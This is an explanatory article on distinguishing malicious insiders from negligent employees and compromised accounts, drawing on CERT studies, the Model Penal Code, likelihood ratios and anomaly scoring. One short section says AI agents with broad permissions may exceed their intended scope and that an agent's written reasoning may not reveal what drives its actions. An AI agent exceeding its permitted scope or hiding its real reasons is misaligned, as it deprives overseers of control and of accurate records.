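# Telling malicious insiders from negligent ones in organizational security

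## What an insider is and what an investigator has to decide

An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or partner who has or had authorized access to an organization's systems or data. Some insiders harm the organization on purpose, and others do so through carelessness or an honest mistake. Sometimes an outsider causes the harm by using an insider's stolen password without the insider's knowledge. All of this happens through accounts that the organization set up, so the first records an investigator sees can look the same.

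Suppose a database administrator's account deletes three of a company's customer databases at 11:14 on a Friday night. The account had permission to do this, because administrators sometimes need to delete databases. The company's log accurately records the account name, the time, the network address of the connection and the command for each deletion, but at least four different sequences of events could have produced the same entries.

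In one story the administrator has a grievance and wants the company to suffer. Deletion is a common way of doing that. *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (Theis, 2020) lists it first among its examples of insider sabotage, and the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman et al., 2021) counts 91 incidents in which a saboteur deleted critical data, second only to the 135 in which one altered it. But the guide's collection of more than 3,000 incidents includes only cases that ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, so it can show how saboteurs work but not how often a deletion turns out to be sabotage.

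The log would look the same if the administrator had only been in a hurry. Suppose the company requires a colleague to approve every deletion. The colleague had gone home, the disks were nearly full, and the administrator was fairly sure that the databases were old copies, so she deleted them without approval. This is a knowing violation, because she broke the rule deliberately but meant no harm.

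Or she broke no rule. She had approval to delete three test databases, but she connected to the wrong server.

She may also have been asleep while someone else used her password. Security staff call a legitimate account compromised when someone other than its owner is using it. A username is therefore weak evidence of who was at the keyboard. Gardner and colleagues advise organizations to corroborate it, because an intruder may work through other people's accounts or try to frame their owners. Rex Booth, security chief of the identity-management company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice, a mistake and a compromised account apart when legitimate credentials are in use.

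### What makes an insider malicious

Much of the vocabulary here comes from CERT, a cybersecurity research division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CERT began in 1988 as a small group responding to computer security incidents, according to the institute's *The CERT Division*. It has studied insiders since 2001, when it started work on the subject with the US Secret Service.

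The CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018) defines a malicious insider as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who meets two conditions. The person has or had authorized access to the organization's network, system or data, and "intentionally exceeded or intentionally used that access" in a way that damaged the organization's information, its systems or the physical well-being of its workforce. Information is damaged when it loses confidentiality (the wrong people see it), integrity (it is no longer correct) or availability (it is gone when someone needs it, as with the deleted databases).

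In that wording, "intentionally" describes the access, not the harm. Read literally, the definition makes the administrator in a hurry a malicious insider, since she used her access intentionally and damage followed. But she also fits the guide's separate category of unintentional insiders, who cause harm without malicious intent. The older version by Cappelli, Moore and colleagues (2009), in *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, uses "exceeded or misused" and has the same problem. Gardner and colleagues avoid it in their glossary by defining a malicious insider as one who has intent to harm. This test is clearer but harder to apply, because the investigator has to establish what the person wanted as well as what the person did.

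The versions all describe an insider who deliberately misuses access in a way that harms the organization. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether the misuse was deliberate.

### Four states of mind

Criminal lawyers had the same trouble with the word "maliciously". H2O's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a model statute for American legislatures, recommends dropping such words, which have no fixed meaning. The code instead defines four states of mind, ordered from most to least culpable.

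| State of mind | Meaning | In the deleted databases |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious aim | She wants the customer data gone |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that the result will follow | She wipes the server to hide files she stole from it, knowing that the customer data will go too |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of a serious and unjustified risk and goes ahead | She sees a warning that the server may be live, and confirms because she has a train to catch |
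| Negligence | The person fails to notice a serious and unjustified risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | She never looks at the server's name, which is at the top of her window |

For recklessness and negligence, the *Model Penal Code* also requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, so an ordinary slip is neither. An administrator who typed a command on the wrong server because a technician had swapped the labels was not even negligent if any careful administrator would have done the same. Under the Code, a mistake of fact is a defense whenever it rules out the state of mind the offense requires.

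The Code applies these terms to each element of an offense separately, which helps a good deal with the knowing violation. The administrator who skipped the approval knew that she was breaking a rule. Toward the loss of the data she may have been reckless, negligent, or neither, depending on how good her reasons were for thinking the databases were old copies. An investigator who has shown that she broke the rule on purpose still has to establish whether she meant to destroy anything. With a compromised account, the terms in the table apply to the intruder. The account's owner has no state of mind about the deletion, although she may have been negligent with her password.

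Workplace guidance sometimes uses the legal terms differently from the law. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), says that negligent insiders generally know the security policies "but choose to ignore them", and classes them as unintentional threats. Under the Code, someone who knows the policy and the danger behind it but goes ahead anyway is reckless. A report that calls the administrator "negligent" could therefore mean either that she saw the warning or that she missed it, and a lawyer would assume that she missed it.

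### Why the verdict matters

Under American federal law, an insider's liability for computer damage depends heavily on whether the damage was intentional. Title 18, section 1030 of the U.S. Code (2014), the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has three offenses of damaging a computer. The first covers anyone who knowingly sends a command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorization. The other two cover reckless damage and damage of any kind, but only if the person accessed the computer without authorization. In 2009 the Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section listed basic maximum sentences of ten years for intentional damage, five for reckless damage and one for the remaining offense.

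The administrator was authorized to access the server. If she intended the damage, she faces the most serious of the three charges. If she was merely reckless, the other two, as worded, do not seem to apply to her unless a prosecutor can show that her access had already lapsed. An intruder with her password could face any of the three.

Permission to delete things is not a complete defense to the first charge. In *United States v. Michael Thomas*, an IT worker appealed his conviction, arguing that his routine duties gave him authority to damage the computer. The appeals court upheld the conviction. The law firm Fenwick, in *Appellate Court Rules IT Worker Liable Under CFAA for Sabotaging Employers Network*, reads the decision as covering insiders who exceed their permission and cause damage, as well as outsiders who never had permission.

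Most incidents will never interest a prosecutor, but the employer still has to decide how to respond. Discipline makes sense for someone who knowingly broke a rule, though the employer may also want to find out why the rule was so inconvenient to follow at the time. Retraining suits an administrator who did not know how to check which server she was on. If the servers were mislabeled, neither will help, and the company needs to fix the labels. It could also make deletions reversible for a few days, or adopt the two-person rule that Gardner and colleagues describe, which requires two people to take part in a task. If an intruder compromised an account, the company needs to replace the account's credentials and check what else the intruder accessed.

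These remedies are poor substitutes for one another. If the company fires the administrator over a mislabeled server, her replacement inherits the server. If it sends a saboteur on a training course, the saboteur returns with the same grievance and permissions. If it only disciplines the owner of a stolen password, the thief can still log in. Judging hastily can make matters worse even when the company identifies the right person. Theis lists inadequate investigation and summary dismissal among the organizational responses that raise insider risk.

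### What the investigator has to work with

The basic record is the access log, which shows which account did what, to which resource, and when. For remote connections, Gardner and colleagues recommend logging the account, the connection and disconnection times, and the network address. They also find it useful to monitor failed logins and why they failed. In the Friday case, six failed attempts from an unfamiliar address just before the successful login would suggest an intruder but would not prove it, since an employee could have mistyped the password from a hotel.

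Investigators can rarely settle much from one log, so they build a timeline, which places events from several records in one checked order. They have to check the order because clocks disagree. If the door system runs seven minutes slow, it can show the administrator leaving the building before the deletion when she left after it. A timeline for the Friday case might combine the database log with door records, the approval system, email and the personnel file. An approved request to delete test databases, filed that afternoon, would support an honest mistake. A dismissal letter from that morning would make sabotage more plausible.

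An investigator can judge whether an action is unusual by comparing it with a baseline, a picture of what the account usually does. Gardner and colleagues describe how the choice of period can make a baseline misleading. If the period is too short, a temporary surge such as a database backup can make normal activity look higher than it is. If the period is too long, misconduct already under way is more likely to count as normal.

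Even a good baseline shows only that something is unusual. In one of the guide's cases, a senior financial analyst came into the office every Sunday and copied 20,000 mortgage applicants' records to a flash drive. He took more than two million records over two years and sold them. His employer had noticed the odd hours but attributed them to hard work.

The employer had a fact that fitted two explanations and did not ask how much better it fitted one than the other. The likelihood ratio is a way of asking. It is the number of times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another:

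likelihood ratio = P(evidence | explanation A) ÷ P(evidence | explanation B)

Suppose the timeline shows that the account switched off the nightly backup an hour before the deletions. Suppose also, with invented figures, that this happens in 40 out of 100 cases of sabotage and, for some unrelated reason, in 4 out of 100 honest mistakes. The ratio is 40 ÷ 4, or 10. The investigator multiplies this ratio by the odds of sabotage before the discovery. If a mistake had seemed twenty times as likely as sabotage, the odds of sabotage rise from 1:20 to 10:20. Between those two explanations, the chance of sabotage is now one in three, so a mistake is still more likely despite the strong evidence.

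A ratio also applies to only one pair of explanations. An intruder planning to demand a ransom has as much reason to switch off the backup as a vengeful administrator has. If intruders also do it in 40 cases out of 100, the ratio between sabotage and a compromised account is 1, and finding the backup switched off doesn't help the investigator decide which of the two occurred, though the network address might.

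Real figures are hard to get. A collection of proven cases like CERT's could in principle supply the 40, but the 4 would have to come from records of ordinary administrators' mistakes, which seldom end up in court.

### When the account belongs to an AI agent

The account in the Friday case could belong to an AI agent, which is an AI model that uses tools and accounts to carry out tasks, often for hours without a person stepping in. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust told SecureWorld that organizations are giving such agents broad and often persistent permissions, and that without proper governance the agents can expose data or exceed their intended scope without anyone intending it.

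Official guidance does not yet reflect this. CISA revised its insider threat guide on September 9, 2026. *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive, but not its broader role in insider incidents. CERT's definitions likewise refer to individuals and employees. Booth would widen the category of insider to include AI agents.

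An investigator looking into an AI agent's deletions may have a transcript of the agent's inputs, written reasoning, actions and results, which is a kind of record no employee leaves. The reasoning the model writes before it acts, called its chain of thought, may not show everything that drives the action, so it may not be enough to establish or rule out malicious intent.

The legal vocabulary also fits agents awkwardly. The *Model Penal Code* defines its four states of mind for a "person", a term that covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and associations. An investigator who calls an agent reckless is applying the term beyond that definition, and has to say what in the transcript would count as being aware of the risk.

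## The Secret Service and CERT sabotage study of 2005

CERT's work with the US Secret Service led to the Insider Threat Study in 2002, which measured how often known saboteurs had behaved in particular ways. The researchers found 149 cases of insider misuse and published four reports on partly overlapping subsets of these. The second report, *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), covers 49 incidents of sabotage in the United States between 1996 and 2002.

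The Secret Service supplied behavioral researchers from its National Threat Assessment Center, which had earlier studied people who posed a threat to public officials and schoolchildren. CERT supplied the technical knowledge.

### Choosing and tracing the cases

The study covered insiders who had intentionally exceeded or misused their access in a way that affected the security of their organization's data, systems or daily operations. The organization had to belong to a critical infrastructure sector, such as banking, telecommunications or public health. For the sabotage report, Keeney and colleagues included only insiders whose main goal was to damage the organization or harm a particular person, leaving out those who acted mainly for money or to steal information.

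The researchers found the cases by searching news and court databases and the Secret Service's computer-fraud investigations. For each case, they worked backward from the damage to when the insider first had the idea, looking for anything the insider had said or done along the way, online or offline. They read investigative reports, court records and news articles, and interviewed representatives of 25 companies and 39 police or prosecuting agencies, plus one of the insiders. They then answered several hundred questions about each case, on subjects such as motive, planning, technical method and the organization's response.

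The sources lacked some information for some cases, so each percentage is based only on the cases with data. Keeney and colleagues flag a figure when more than a tenth of the cases are missing. For example, they report that 65% of organizations failed to change the passwords of shared accounts when an employee left, but they had information on only 26 cases, so the figure represents about 17 organizations. Even when data exist for all 49 cases, a single case changes a percentage by about two points.

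### Grievances and preparations

In 92% of the cases, a specific event or series of events triggered the sabotage. The most common was losing the job (47%), followed by a dispute with a current or former employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%). Before the incident, 85% of the insiders held a grievance, nearly always about work, and 84% acted at least partly out of revenge.

The revenge figure depends heavily on how the researchers chose the cases. They excluded people who acted mainly for money, so those who remained were likely to be angry. The security writer Bruce Schneier made much the same complaint that month in *Insider Threats* (2005), where he called most of the report obvious.

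Someone had noticed worrying or inappropriate behavior in 80% of the insiders before they attacked. That figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes lateness, absence, arguments with coworkers and poor performance. In the 42 cases with disciplinary data, only 31% of the insiders had a disciplinary record.

Keeney and colleagues found that 62% of the insiders had planned the harm. In 47% of the cases, the insider did something overt to prepare, such as stealing copies of backups. In 27%, the insider made technical preparations by testing logic bombs (hidden code that runs at a set time or when a set event occurs), sabotaging backups or installing backdoors (secret ways into a system). Most of the saboteurs in the study left no technical preparations that the researchers could identify, so sabotage remains quite possible even if the investigator of the Friday deletions finds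 none.

In 31% of the cases, other people, usually coworkers, knew something about the insider's plans, intentions or activities. One company's network manager set up a webcam in the computer room to watch his colleagues from home, and he would phone them to report what he had seen. They attributed most of his behavior to his being an average "weird tech guy". After he lost his job, he told a coworker by phone that he had backdoors into the network and would use them to take it down. He then crashed a server and stopped the company's interstate and foreign business for two and a half days. The coworker did not mention the threat until a conference call for the study, when the company's vice president of information services first heard of it.

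Another case closely resembles the Friday one. A database expert with more than four years of excellent reviews complained to human resources about her supervisor and male coworkers. Human resources took no action, her reviews got worse and her employer demoted her. She resigned, and two months later learned that her new employer had received only the bad reviews. She used a shared administrators' account to delete crucial data from her old employer's database, and 115 employees spent 1,800 hours recovering and re-entering it. Recovery took so long because the backups had coincidentally failed too. An investigator who took that failure as proof of planning would have been mistaken, even though the deletion was malicious.

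### Whose account it was

At the time of the attack, 59% of the saboteurs had already left the organization, and 43% of all the saboteurs still had authorized access. In 31% of the cases the employer had disabled the insider's access but the insider got in anyway, and in 26% the employer had never disabled it. Dawn Cappelli of CERT, who co-wrote the report, told PropertyCasualty360 in *Secret Service, CERT Analyze Insider Computer Sabotage* (2005) that some organizations completely neglect to disable access, while others overlook a single gap that the insider then finds.

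One such gap was a remote session that a company did not close when it fired a software engineer. He had logged in to the company's network from home earlier that week and left the session running. Disabling his access stopped him from making new connections, but the old one still worked when he got home, and he used it to delete several critical files from the manufacturing system.

In 33% of the cases, the saboteur used another person's username and password, and in 20%, an unauthorized account that the saboteur had created. Only 30% used their own credentials. Evidence that an account was compromised therefore doesn't rule out a malicious insider. If the investigator shows that someone else used the administrator's password on Friday night, that may clear the administrator, but the intruder could still be a current or former colleague.

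Comparing account activity with a baseline would rarely have revealed these attacks in advance. In 92% of the cases in which an insider compromised an account, there was no sign of suspicious activity on that account before the first incident.

The hour of the deletion doesn't help much either. Insiders carried out 58% of the attacks outside normal working hours, so 11:14 p.m. on a Friday would be an unremarkable time for sabotage. But administrators also do legitimate maintenance at night, when fewer people are using the systems. To know whether the hour is suspicious, the investigator would need to know how often administrators delete the wrong thing during night maintenance.

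### How the saboteurs were caught

Most organizations learned of the attack from its effects. Someone noticed an irregularity in the data or the system in 63% of cases, and a system failed in 42%, with some overlap. People outside the security staff, including customers, detected 71% of the incidents. Customers sometimes found they couldn't get in while the system administrator was discovering the damage.

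Finding the person responsible was mostly manual work, and system logs helped to identify 70% of the perpetrators. Where investigators used logs for this, the kinds they used were:

| Kind of log | Share of the cases in which logs identified the insider |
|---|---|
| Remote access | 73% |
| File access | 37% |
| Changes to system files | 37% |
| Database or application | 30% |
| Email | 13% |

Investigators relied most often on remote access logs, probably because the insider attacked entirely by remote access in 56% of the cases. They also used the insider's own network address (33%), phone records (28%) and the username (24%).

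In 76% of the cases, the insiders took steps to hide their identity, their actions or both, for example by deleting log entries, creating unauthorized accounts or faking a network address. One insider also framed his supervisor. He was called in to fix a network failure and fixed it fairly quickly. He then put a logic bomb on the system, forged a log entry to show that the supervisor had downloaded it, and presented both as evidence that the supervisor had caused the failure.

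In these figures, Keeney and colleagues report how often logs led to a person, but not how often logs helped anyone decide that the damage was deliberate, because every case in the collection had already been judged deliberate. Innocent people have less to hide, but concealment does not prove intent, since an employee who has wiped the wrong server by mistake and fears for her job also has a reason to delete the record of it. The study cannot show how many employees do this.

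### The missing accidents

An incident entered the study only after people had noticed the damage, traced it to an insider and concluded that the insider had acted on purpose. The case then had to reach a newspaper, a court or the Secret Service. If an administrator deleted customer databases because she had connected to the wrong server, and her employer accepted that this was a mistake, the case would not be included.

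Prosecutors charged 90% of the insiders in the study. Of those charged, 83% were found guilty at trial or pleaded guilty, and another 5% pleaded no contest, so we can be fairly confident that the cases involve real saboteurs. But the study includes no careless administrators, honest mistakes, or employees who had a grievance and did nothing about it, so nobody can tell from it whether the warning signs separate malice from error.

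The study found worrying behavior, such as lateness, arguments or poor performance, in 80% of the saboteurs. If researchers had asked the same questions about administrators who deleted databases by accident and found such behavior in 8% of them, the likelihood ratio would be 80 ÷ 8, or 10, which is strong evidence of sabotage. At 40%, the ratio would be 2, and at 80% it would be 1, which means the behavior would not help tell the two groups apart. The 2005 figures are compatible with all three of these hypothetical rates. The 8% rate seems too low, since people who already perform badly may well be more likely to make mistakes.

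A researcher who works backward from an attack to find when the insider first thought of it assumes that there was such a moment. The same search through the months before an accidental deletion would sometimes turn up a quarrel with a manager or a disappointing review, which could be mistaken for a trigger. The network manager's colleagues found ways to explain his webcam while he worked there, but people describing a coworker after an attack know what happened and may remember his earlier behavior as a sign of it.

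Keeney and colleagues acknowledged part of this. They warned that organizations are often reluctant to report insiders, even to the police, so their cases "may or may not be representative" of those missing from media, court and Secret Service records. They promised to "articulate only what we found among these known cases" and said that this limited how far anyone could generalize. Schneier thought the report didn't seem to acknowledge that it covered only attacks someone had noticed. That was a little unfair, and a reader of his blog quoted the caveat back at him. His argument that a disrupted network is much easier to notice than a theft was stronger.

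The caveat, however, is about saboteurs who were never discovered. Even a study of every saboteur in the country would include no accidents, such as an employee deleting a database by mistake.

Researchers who later used the same material recognized that they needed more data. *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) recommended collecting data on how common the risk factors are in proportion to actual insider attacks, and on technical actions that do not indicate sabotage. *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) used 30 of the 49 cases to model how sabotage develops. Moore and colleagues wrote that findings from such comparisons cannot be generalized "with any degree of confidence", and saw the method's value in helping people understand the circumstances around an attack.

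### The banking cases

The study's first report, *Insider Threat Study* (2004) by Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, examined 23 incidents in banking and finance, carried out by 26 insiders. Fifteen incidents were fraud, four were theft of intellectual property and only four were sabotage.

| | Keeney and colleagues, sabotage | Randazzo and colleagues, banking |
|---|---|---|
| Acted at least partly from revenge | 84% | 23% |
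| Held a technical job | 86% | 23% |
| Had authorized access at the time | 43% | 78% |
| Had shown worrying behavior | 80% | 39% |
| Attacked during normal working hours | 42% | 70% |

The 39% differs from the banking report's headline figure of 27% because of how missing data are counted. Randazzo and colleagues had information on this point for only 18 of the 26 insiders, and seven of the 18 had shown worrying behavior. The report divides those seven by all 26, which in effect counts the eight insiders without data as well behaved. Keeney and colleagues left such cases out, so 39% is the fairer figure to compare with theirs.

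Money was the usual motive in the banking cases (81%), and someone stealing from an employer has reason to stay on good terms and keep the job. One insider, a well-paid salesman valued by coworkers and managers, committed credit card fraud after ten years of outstanding service. A personnel file with no record of conflict is therefore weak evidence of innocence, at least until the investigator has ruled out fraud.

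The third report also shows how much the percentages depend on the mix of cases. Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore (2008), in *Insider Threat Study*, studied 52 incidents in information technology and telecommunications, including sabotage, fraud and theft. A specific event had triggered 73% of them, compared with 92% in the sabotage report, and 56% of the insiders had held a grievance, compared with 85%. An investigator looking at three deleted databases doesn't yet know whether someone deleted them in revenge, to cover up a theft or by mistake. Different percentages apply to revenge and to covering up a theft, and the Insider Threat Study has none for mistakes.

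## Warning signs before an attack and how far they predict

The percentages from the Insider Threat Study describe saboteurs without explaining how an ordinary employee becomes one. In 2008, Moore and colleagues tried to explain this with system dynamics, a method that diagrams a problem as variables joined by arrows to make feedback loops visible. These loops can be reinforcing, where a change feeds back on itself and grows, or balancing, where a change sets off something that counteracts it.

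The model is based on 30 sabotage cases, chosen because their files held enough information. The technical report gives this number in both its abstract and its text, although the abstract on Open Measure's wiki page about the work, *Moore et al., 2008*, gives 54.

### How a disappointed employee becomes a saboteur

For teaching purposes, Moore and colleagues invented a company called iAssemble and a system administrator called Ian, whose story follows the model closely. Ian was the only administrator for four years, wrote the software that ran the company's systems, and had complete control over them. His situation fits the model's first reinforcing loop, in which each expectation that lax managers fulfill leads the employee to expect more. How fast the expectations rise depends partly on the employee's personal predispositions. Ian was arrogant at work and had a drinking problem.

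Then the company grew, and Ian failed to get the new job of lead system administrator. Moore and colleagues call this the precipitating event. It usually takes away some freedom or recognition that the employee is used to, so it can look harmless to everyone else. One of their examples is a new supervisor who starts enforcing existing rules on computer use. The gap between what the employee expected and what he got makes him disgruntled.

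Disgruntlement often shows first in behavior. The employee quarrels with coworkers, arrives late or does worse work, and a manager who notices may reprimand him, demote him or cut his system privileges. This may stop the bad behavior, but the employee may instead take it as a new grievance and behave worse, which earns him another reprimand. Moore and colleagues think the outcome depends largely on his predispositions, which his manager may be unable to judge. They suggest that managers also try constructive conversation or offer counseling.

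An employee who attacks usually prepares first. He may install malicious software, sabotage backups or create a secret account, and the company could discover any of these technical precursors if it were looking. Some of them also give him an access path (a route to a critical system) that the company doesn't know about. Hidden paths make his other preparations harder to discover, which may embolden him to make more. Months before iAssemble fired Ian, he had shared passwords with a coworker. On the day he was fired, he used the coworker's account to plant a logic bomb, which went off a week later and deleted the programs he had written.

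A path can also become unknown without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a manager gives a software developer the administrator password during a busy period, keeps no record of it and later resigns. The developer can still get in, but nobody else at the company knows. So if the investigator of the Friday deletions finds an undocumented route into the database server, she has to ask whether the administrator built it or the company lost track of it.

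The last loop in the model is the "trust trap". Managers who trust their staff tend to let monitoring lapse. They then discover fewer precursors, so the risk of an attack seems lower and their trust grows, even though precursors may have gone undetected.

### How common the signs were

According to Moore and colleagues, 97% of the 30 saboteurs had attracted attention for worrying behavior, and 87% had left technical precursors that the employer failed to detect. The 87% is surprising because the 30 cases come from the 49 in the 2005 study, which found technical preparations in only 27%. The choice of cases can't explain the difference, since 87% of 30 is 26 saboteurs, twice the roughly 13 that the 2005 study found among all 49.

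The likely explanation is that the newer category is much wider. It includes failing to make backups, failing to document software and using the internet inappropriately at work. An overstretched administrator could do all of these without meaning harm, so they are poor evidence of sabotage rather than carelessness.

Moore and colleagues found the predispositions in all 30 saboteurs and wrote that they explain why some insiders attack while coworkers in the same conditions do not. But the researchers had no comparable files on the coworkers, so they could not check whether the coworkers had the same predispositions. Their examples include bullying and previous arrests, but also panic attacks and seizure disorders. A company that treated seizures as a warning sign would mostly flag people with epilepsy who were not planning sabotage.

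### The critical path

Eric Shaw, a psychologist who had collaborated on the CERT model, later helped to set out a broader one that also covers espionage and workplace violence. Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, describe a "critical path" with four elements:

- **Predispositions** that the person brings to the job, such as a psychiatric disorder that affects judgment, poor social skills, a history of breaking rules or contacts with an adversary.
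- **Stressors**, which may be personal, professional or financial.
- **Concerning behaviors** that managers or coworkers could notice, such as security violations or unreported foreign travel.
- **Problematic organizational responses**, which include ignoring the behavior, investigating it badly and dismissing the person abruptly.

Risk rises as these factors accumulate, which they tend to do in roughly that order. Shaw and Sellers stress that only a small minority of people with the predispositions ever offend, and that a good response from the employer can keep someone from offending.

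One reported example of a bad response involves a chief information officer who lost his job for using his position to monitor executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said afterward that he did it because security staff had treated him rudely and angrily. This is weak evidence, because a hacker has an obvious interest in blaming his victim, but it fits the CERT model's loop in which sanctions make matters worse.

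The evidence for the other elements also has gaps. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 92% of insiders had experienced at least one negative event at work before giving information to a foreign government. But these events include poor performance reviews, interpersonal problems and a stressful work environment, and most people could report at least one of those after a few years in a job. The claim about chronological order is based on an unpublished manuscript, and Shaw and Sellers list the order of events as a hypothesis that researchers could still test.

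They also apply the path to Benedict Arnold, the American general who went over to the British in 1780. He fits it well. He was a show-off with a record of fights, he had war injuries and money troubles, he wrote a petulant letter to Congress, and George Washington did not realize how disaffected he was. But plenty of other officers in that war had wounds, debts and complaints about Congress and stayed loyal. Shaw and Sellers warn that hindsight creates the impression of "writing on the wall" and that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established". They recommend the path mainly for setting priorities among employees who have already come to the attention of security staff.

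Some of the same elements also appear in accidents. In *Understanding Insider Threat*, Nurse, Buckley and colleagues (2014) built a framework for both malicious and accidental insiders from 80 cases and refined it with another 99. The framework's precipitating events include dismissal and divorce, but also a lack of training. They link personality to both malicious behavior and susceptibility to scams, but conclude that traits alone are not enough to identify an attacker, noting that a very narcissistic employee might be the perfect choice for some jobs.

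### Signs that differ by crime

The CERT model begins with a grievance, so it fits sabotage better than fraud. In the 2005 study, 57% of the saboteurs had seemed disgruntled to other people. In the 2004 banking study by Randazzo and colleagues, where most incidents were fraud, managers had identified only 17% of the insiders as disgruntled. That figure may be too low if the researchers counted insiders with missing data as not disgruntled, as they in effect did with worrying behavior.

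Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012), in a further *Insider Threat Study*, repeat the 17% figure but give no equivalent for the 67 insiders in their own study of financial fraud. They report that these insiders had worked for their employers for an average of more than five years before the fraud began, and that no common event, such as a divorce or a bankruptcy, immediately preceded it. The employers then took an average of almost 32 months to detect the fraud.

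Cummings and colleagues explain the fraud using the "fraud triangle", which the criminologist Donald Cressey developed in the 1950s after interviewing imprisoned embezzlers. Cressey thought that fraud requires pressure (such as a debt the person can't admit to), an opportunity, and a rationalization (such as that the money is only a loan). An investigator using the triangle would watch more for unexplained wealth than for arguments in the office.

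The trust trap appears in fraud too. One accountant did her job so well that her employer put her in sole charge of two clients' accounts. One client was her supervisor's staffing agency. She added a fake employee to its payroll and paid herself through it for six years, until the supervisor, who was about to buy a house, noticed that a large amount of cash was missing.

CERT's larger case collection shows further differences, which Cummings and colleagues set out by type of crime:

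| | Sabotage | Theft of intellectual property | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual motive | Revenge for a perceived injustice | Advantage in a new job or business | Money |
| Usual insider | Technical staff with privileged access | Scientists, engineers, programmers and salespeople | Non-managers such as help desk and data entry staff |
| Usual timing | Preparation before leaving, damage afterward | Close to resignation | Over a long period while employed |
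| Dissatisfaction with the employer | Typical | Typical of people who feel they own the work, less so of those who recruit others to steal | Not part of the usual pattern |

This table shows only tendencies. About half the fraudsters in the 2012 study were managers, contrary to the usual pattern. Two other insiders in the study were saboteurs, and both matched the 2008 model. Their employers had reprimanded and then dismissed them, and they had set up the attack before leaving.

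### Ten thousand employees and five saboteurs

Suppose that a company has 10,000 employees, of whom five are saboteurs, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of saboteurs and 10% of everyone else. These figures are invented. If the company checks all its staff for the sign, it will find:

- 80% of 5 saboteurs = 4 people
- 10% of 9,995 others = about 1,000 people

So the company flags about 1,004 people, of whom 4, or 0.4%, are saboteurs. The sign is informative, since an employee who shows it is eight times as likely to be a saboteur as one picked at random, but the chance is still small. If the company dismissed everyone it flagged, it would miss one saboteur and give about 1,000 innocent people a grievance.

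Moore and colleagues recognized that such low base rates (the share of people who are saboteurs) would always make it hard to study insiders before they attack. They also thought that technical and behavioral warning signs together indicate more risk than behavioral signs alone. Combining signs does help. If a second sign had the same rates as the first and were independent of it, about 103 people would show both, but only three of them, or 3%, would be saboteurs, and the company would now miss two saboteurs out of five. Real signs are seldom independent. Someone who is often late is also more likely to get a bad performance review, so the review may add little information.

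The same sign is much more useful after an incident. Suppose the investigator of the Friday deletions has ruled out an intruder and thinks sabotage and carelessness equally likely, then learns that the administrator showed the warning sign. If 80% of saboteurs and 10% of careless employees show it, the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 10, or 8, and the probability of sabotage rises from 50% to 8 ÷ 9, or 89%. The sign is equally accurate in both cases, but the investigator started from odds of one to one, while the company that screened all its staff started from odds of about one to 2,000.

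But the 10% is the rate among staff in general, and the investigator needs the rate among employees who cause this kind of damage through carelessness. If 30% of them show the sign, the probability of sabotage falls to 73%. If 60% do, it falls to 57%, barely higher than before she checked for the sign.

There is good reason to expect a higher rate. The CERT model's stressful events include divorce and a death in the family, and its behavioral precursors include mood swings, absence and poor performance. People who are stressed or overworked are also more prone to mistakes. An administrator going through a divorce may arrive late, be short-tempered and work on the wrong server by mistake, all in the same week.

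Only a comparison with people who did not offend could show how far a warning sign predicts an attack. Cummings and colleagues define a precursor as something researchers hypothesize to be associated with a crime, and say that it indicates increased risk if a comparison with control cases confirms the association. They did not make this comparison because it is difficult to find groups of people who have the same risk characteristics but differ in whether they go on to offend.

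### How software scores unusual behavior

Nobody can read the logs of 10,000 employees, so companies use software to pick out the accounts that behave unusually. A simple anomaly score measures how far an account has moved from its baseline:

anomaly score = (observed value − baseline average) ÷ baseline standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the account's behavior normally varies. Suppose the administrator's account deletes an average of one database a week, with a standard deviation of one. In the week of the Friday incident it deletes three, so the score is (3 − 1) ÷ 1, or 2. For an account that almost never deletes anything, with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, three deletions would score almost 10. More complex systems combine many measures, such as login times and files copied, or compare an account with those of people in similar jobs. Security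 staff set a threshold and examine accounts that score above it. If they lower it, they catch more attackers but also investigate more innocent people.

The software calculates the score from the log, and all four explanations of the Friday deletions fit the same log, so the score is the same under each. An investigator can learn from the score that three deletions are unusual for this account, but not why they happened. Extra data, such as an unfamiliar network address, might help, but only if it is more common under one explanation than another.

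A malicious insider can also score low. CERT testified to a US House committee in 2011 that malicious insiders typically perform the same types of online actions as they do every day, "only with malicious intent". The fraud cases support this. Among the cases where Cummings and colleagues knew how the fraud was discovered, audits detected 41%, other non-technical means, such as customer complaints, detected 39%, and software detected only 6%. They acknowledge that these figures may understate the software's effectiveness, since it could have stopped other frauds before anyone called the police.

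### A dataset with the answers written in

Researchers testing a detector need logs in which they already know who the attackers are. Employers rarely share such logs because of privacy and confidentiality, so many researchers have had to use synthetic data. Papers with Code's *Insider Threat Test Dataset* (2020) lists a public collection that CERT generated with the company ExactData, under sponsorship from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

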